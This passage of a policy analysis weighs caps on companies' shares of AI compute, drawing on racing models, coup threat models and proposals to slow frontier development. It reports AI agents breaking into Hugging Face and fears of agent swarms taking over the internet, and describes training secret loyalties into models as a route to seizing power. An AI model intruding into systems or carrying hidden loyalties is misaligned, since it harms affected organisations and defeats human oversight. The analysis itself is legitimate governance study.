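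On the central estimates, no frontier developer comes close to 20% of running compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11%, DeepMind 10% and Anthropic 7%. DeepMind would have had 21% if its use was at the top of Epoch AI's range and only 12 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, but both assumptions are extreme. Google would probably stay under the limit even if all its own uses, such as ranking search results, were counted. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which leaves about 12% of the world's running compute for everything else.

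| What the cap counts | Over 20% | Next largest | Change needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned | Google, 25% | Microsoft, 17% | Google sells about 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Cloud spending | Amazon, 26% | Microsoft, 19% | Amazon gives up nearly a quarter of its sales to rivals |
| Running chips used for frontier AI | Nobody | OpenAI, 11% | None |

A cap on users could start to bind soon, though. If chip sales keep growing at the pace Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the world's stock of compute will grow about 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI's compute has been growing fourfold a year, and at that pace its share would pass 20% around mid-2027.

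Anthropic could get there at about the same time. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so Anthropic's compute may be growing about fivefold a year. These are extrapolations from two or three years of data, and a shortage of chips or money could easily make them wrong.

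Once OpenAI and Anthropic reached the cap, their compute could grow only as fast as everyone else's. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total and have about 80% within five years. A cap of 20% on each user would hold their combined share to 40%.

### Would more developers mean more racing?

A cap on owners might help independent developers survive, since more companies would have chips to rent to them. A cap on users would also keep the leading developer closer to its rivals. Some safety researchers think both effects are dangerous, because companies in a close race have less time for precautions.

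Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, and when e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

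Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1, and the best two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The leader's safety level will be just under 0.3, because if the leader were any more careful, the second team could win by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is therefore about 70%. If the second team's capability were 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall to about 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to about 90%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity doubles the safety level for a given lead.

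More teams make a large lead less likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1). With enmity at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams, 83% for five and 86% for six, whereas a team with no rivals would take every precaution.

Information about capability also increases the danger, which surprised the three researchers. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. This gives a regulator a small additional reason to publish total compute but keep each company's figure confidential.

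These percentages are not forecasts. If a field already has five well-funded developers, the model gives only a weak argument against adding a sixth, which raises the risk by about two percentage points. It gives a much stronger argument against shrinking the leader's lead, which a cap on users would do.

One objection to the model is that it leaves out commercial reasons to be careful. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but real customers may avoid a developer whose agents break into other companies' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy a safety practice after job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strength of the effect is hard to judge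 because his main evidence is his own experience of recruiting.

The model also assumes that a single developer would be perfectly careful. A real monopolist could be overconfident, or could hurry because its investors want a return. Outsiders would also have no competitor's models to compare with its own.

### Could one company seize power?

The opposite worry is that a developer with no close rival could do whatever it liked. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, examines this danger. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this check.

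Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into models that the army or the government later relies on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

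A cap on users mainly addresses exclusive access. It would do little about secret loyalties, because a developer with 5% of all compute could plant one in a model the army uses. It also would not restrain a head of state who could give orders to every developer. Against these dangers, Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against using AI to help with a coup, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions.

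Supporters of fewer developers can reply that every additional company with powerful AI is another group that might attempt a coup. But an attempt is less likely to succeed if other companies and the government have systems that are nearly as good. Supporters could also propose a single developer under close government supervision, but the supervisors might then have exclusive access to its systems.

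In the racing model, a large lead gives a developer time to be careful, but in the analysis of coups it also gives that developer the means to overpower everyone else. No percentage cap removes the dangers of both racing and a coup, and the better choice of cap depends partly on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. Rivals can probably catch up before a small lead becomes dangerous if progress is gradual, but a lead of a few months could become overwhelming if each generation of AI greatly speeds up work on the next.

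A law that required every developer to take precautions would ease this conflict, since companies would no longer need a large lead to take them. Without such a law, a cap on users would reduce the danger of a coup but make the race between developers closer.

### Amodei's call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Like the racing model, the essay treats commercial competition as a source of danger.

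Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. For the second, Amodei suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

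The companies would need a waiver because US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement and find it illegal, no matter how good the safety reasons were. The companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together but each set its own timetable.

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have raised the concern that a waiver would protect the companies already in front, PYMNTS reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

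These objections are strongest against a private agreement. If five developers agreed that each could double its compute every year, their shares relative to one another would stay the same, and they would share an interest in keeping out a sixth developer that had not signed. An ownership cap would not prevent this, because five developers with 15% each would all comply with a 20% limit.

A cap could also make an agreement harder to reach. If the cap helped increase the number of frontier developers from five to ten, there would be twice as many companies to persuade, and any one of them could gain by refusing.

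Legislation avoids most of these difficulties. In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be making an agreement with one another, and a holdout would have to obey it too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would also favour established companies, because newcomers can't afford to comply. Audits and resident evaluators do carry that risk. Congress could reduce it by exempting developers with little compute, although a small developer with unusually good methods might escape the rules.

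A speed limit and a share cap would work well together. The speed limit would control how fast the most advanced models improve, and the cap would stop one company from acquiring most of the compute in the meantime.

### What a cap would cost

Large companies can build AI more cheaply because they get discounts on chips and can spread the cost of designing a chip or training a model over more customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them have had little success.

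Suppose a leading model costs $5 billion to develop, so five developers spend $25 billion in total. If a cap led to ten developers, they would have to spend $50 billion to build models of the same size, or split the original $25 billion and spend half as much on each model. Some of the extra spending would be wasted on repeating the same work, but some would pay for ideas that a smaller number of companies might never have tried.

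A cap limiting each user to 20% of AI compute would not yet make any training run smaller. With 16 million H100-equivalents running, each developer could use 3.2 million, nearly twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If a developer later wanted 25% of all compute, the cap would leave it with a fifth fewer chips than it wanted. A three-month training run would then take nearly four months, or the developer could train a smaller model in the same time.

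A cap on owners would affect research less directly. Google would have a new reason to supply its rivals, because under a 20% cap a company could own at most a quarter as much as everyone else combined. Every million H100-equivalents of new TPUs that other companies bought would let Google own another 250,000. The cap might also discourage building when demand rises suddenly. If only Google had the land and electricity to expand, customers would have to wait for another company to build.

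The argument that a cap would help China, which critics are also likely to make, is not very convincing if the cap is 20%. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's compute, so one American company at the cap would have nearly four times as much as all of them. ChinaTalk's estimate is much higher, at about 14%, but that is still less than the cap would allow one American company. The cap also wouldn't limit American compute as a whole, since other American companies could buy what Google couldn't.

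The argument would be much stronger if the cap were 5%, or if China merged its main developers and caught up in chip production. A government could allow for the second case by counting a foreign state's companies as a single owner when it sets the percentage.

A cap's effects would also depend on how it treats shared ownership. Epoch AI notes that outside investors and data-centre developers already own part of some of xAI's data centres, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. If the law counted such a site in full towards every partner's share, companies near the cap might give up joint projects that make large clusters affordable.

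### How far better algorithms weaken a compute cap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds every year as developers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a developer that had a fifth less compute because of a cap could make up the difference in about eleven weeks.

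Cheaper computation doesn't by itself change a company's share of it. If every company can do three times as much with its chips, a company with 20% of the chips still has 20% of what all the chips can do. This is an advantage of a share cap over an absolute limit on computation, which a legislature would have to keep lowering to restrict the same capabilities.

A regulator counting chips would miss the advantage of a company that keeps a better method to itself. If a developer with 20% of all compute gets twice as much out of each chip as everyone else, it has the equivalent of 33%. If its methods are a year ahead, so that it gets three times as much, it has the equivalent of 43%.

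Limiting compute might also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this with 36 innovations used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, used a machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

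Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. A limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit equal to the computation used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His study covers absolute limits, not market shares. A 20% share of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is 4 million H100-equivalents, half a million times his limit of eight. If his limit would have allowed half the innovations, a 20% share cap is unlikely to prevent many innovations or to keep dangerous methods from being discovered.

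This result is less certain because the study counts only published experiments, leaving out researchers' failures and much of the later testing on larger models. It also leaves out the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and methods for improving a model after its main training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so the caps might have ruled out fewer innovations than the study counted.

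The hardware used for a typical innovation has also been doubling every year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is still far less than a 20% share of compute, but AI agents now do some of the research, and running thousands of them takes a lot of compute. A company with more chips could therefore discover new methods faster, and its share of compute would matter more than Barnett's historical data suggest.

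### Other policies for the same harms

Merger review is the least disruptive alternative, because most companies never have to change anything. It can block acquisitions that would let a company raise prices by removing competitors. A 20% cap would stop Microsoft from buying CoreWeave whatever the effect on customers, while merger review could allow the deal if the evidence showed that customers would still have plenty of choice. Merger review is therefore better if the main concern is prices, but it would not stop a company from becoming dangerously powerful by buying chips.

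A duty to serve customers without discrimination would address refusals of supply more directly than a cap. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), law professor Ellen Goodman recommends such duties for compute, including common carriage, the traditional obligation of railways and telephone companies to serve everyone. These duties would let a company keep its economies of scale and would protect a small developer even from a cloud company with only 10% of the market.

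Equal treatment is hard to define when chips are scarce. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips free, OpenAI wants all of them and a start-up wants 20,000. If the company sells to the highest bidder, OpenAI will probably get everything. If it divides the chips in proportion to the requests, the start-up gets nearly 17,000, but both customers then have a reason to ask for more than they need next time. A regulator would have to choose the rationing rule and watch for subtler favouritism, such as slower repairs.

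Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would impose a duty of access at a different point in the supply chain. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from his office, says that certain large online platforms would have to give secure access to AI agents acting for their users, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents. An online shop with its own shopping agent couldn't simply shut out a start-up's agent, and users could change agents without losing access to the platform. This might weaken one company's hold over AI users, but it would not help developers get compute, because it would not require Google to rent out chips or OpenAI to sell API access.

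Unlike a cap or a duty of equal treatment, public compute would help people who can't afford the market price. Goodman points to the National AI Research Resource, a federal effort, and New York's Empire AI, both mostly for research. She also suggests making hyperscalers set aside some capacity for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as cable companies had to set aside channels for public use. One percent of the five hyperscalers' compute at the end of 2025 was about 142,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the number of H100s xAI used to train Grok 2. Setting that much aside would be very valuable for academic and safety research, but it is only 0.7% of the world total, probably too little for even one new frontier developer.

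Tradable allowances would limit the total amount of computation and let companies buy and sell the right to use it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system, based on carbon emissions markets, for running AI models. The system is meant to cut energy use and let academics and small companies earn money by being efficient.

A cap's effect on concentration would depend on who receives the allowances. One method, grandfathering, gives each company a fixed fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 90%, a company that used 50 units gets 45 and one that used 10 gets 9, so the larger company still gets five times as much. A newcomer gets nothing and has to buy allowances from its competitors. Another method, benchmarking, compares each company's efficiency with a standard but doesn't limit its output. Under either method, the richest company could increase its share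 by buying allowances, unless the law also capped the percentage that one company could hold.
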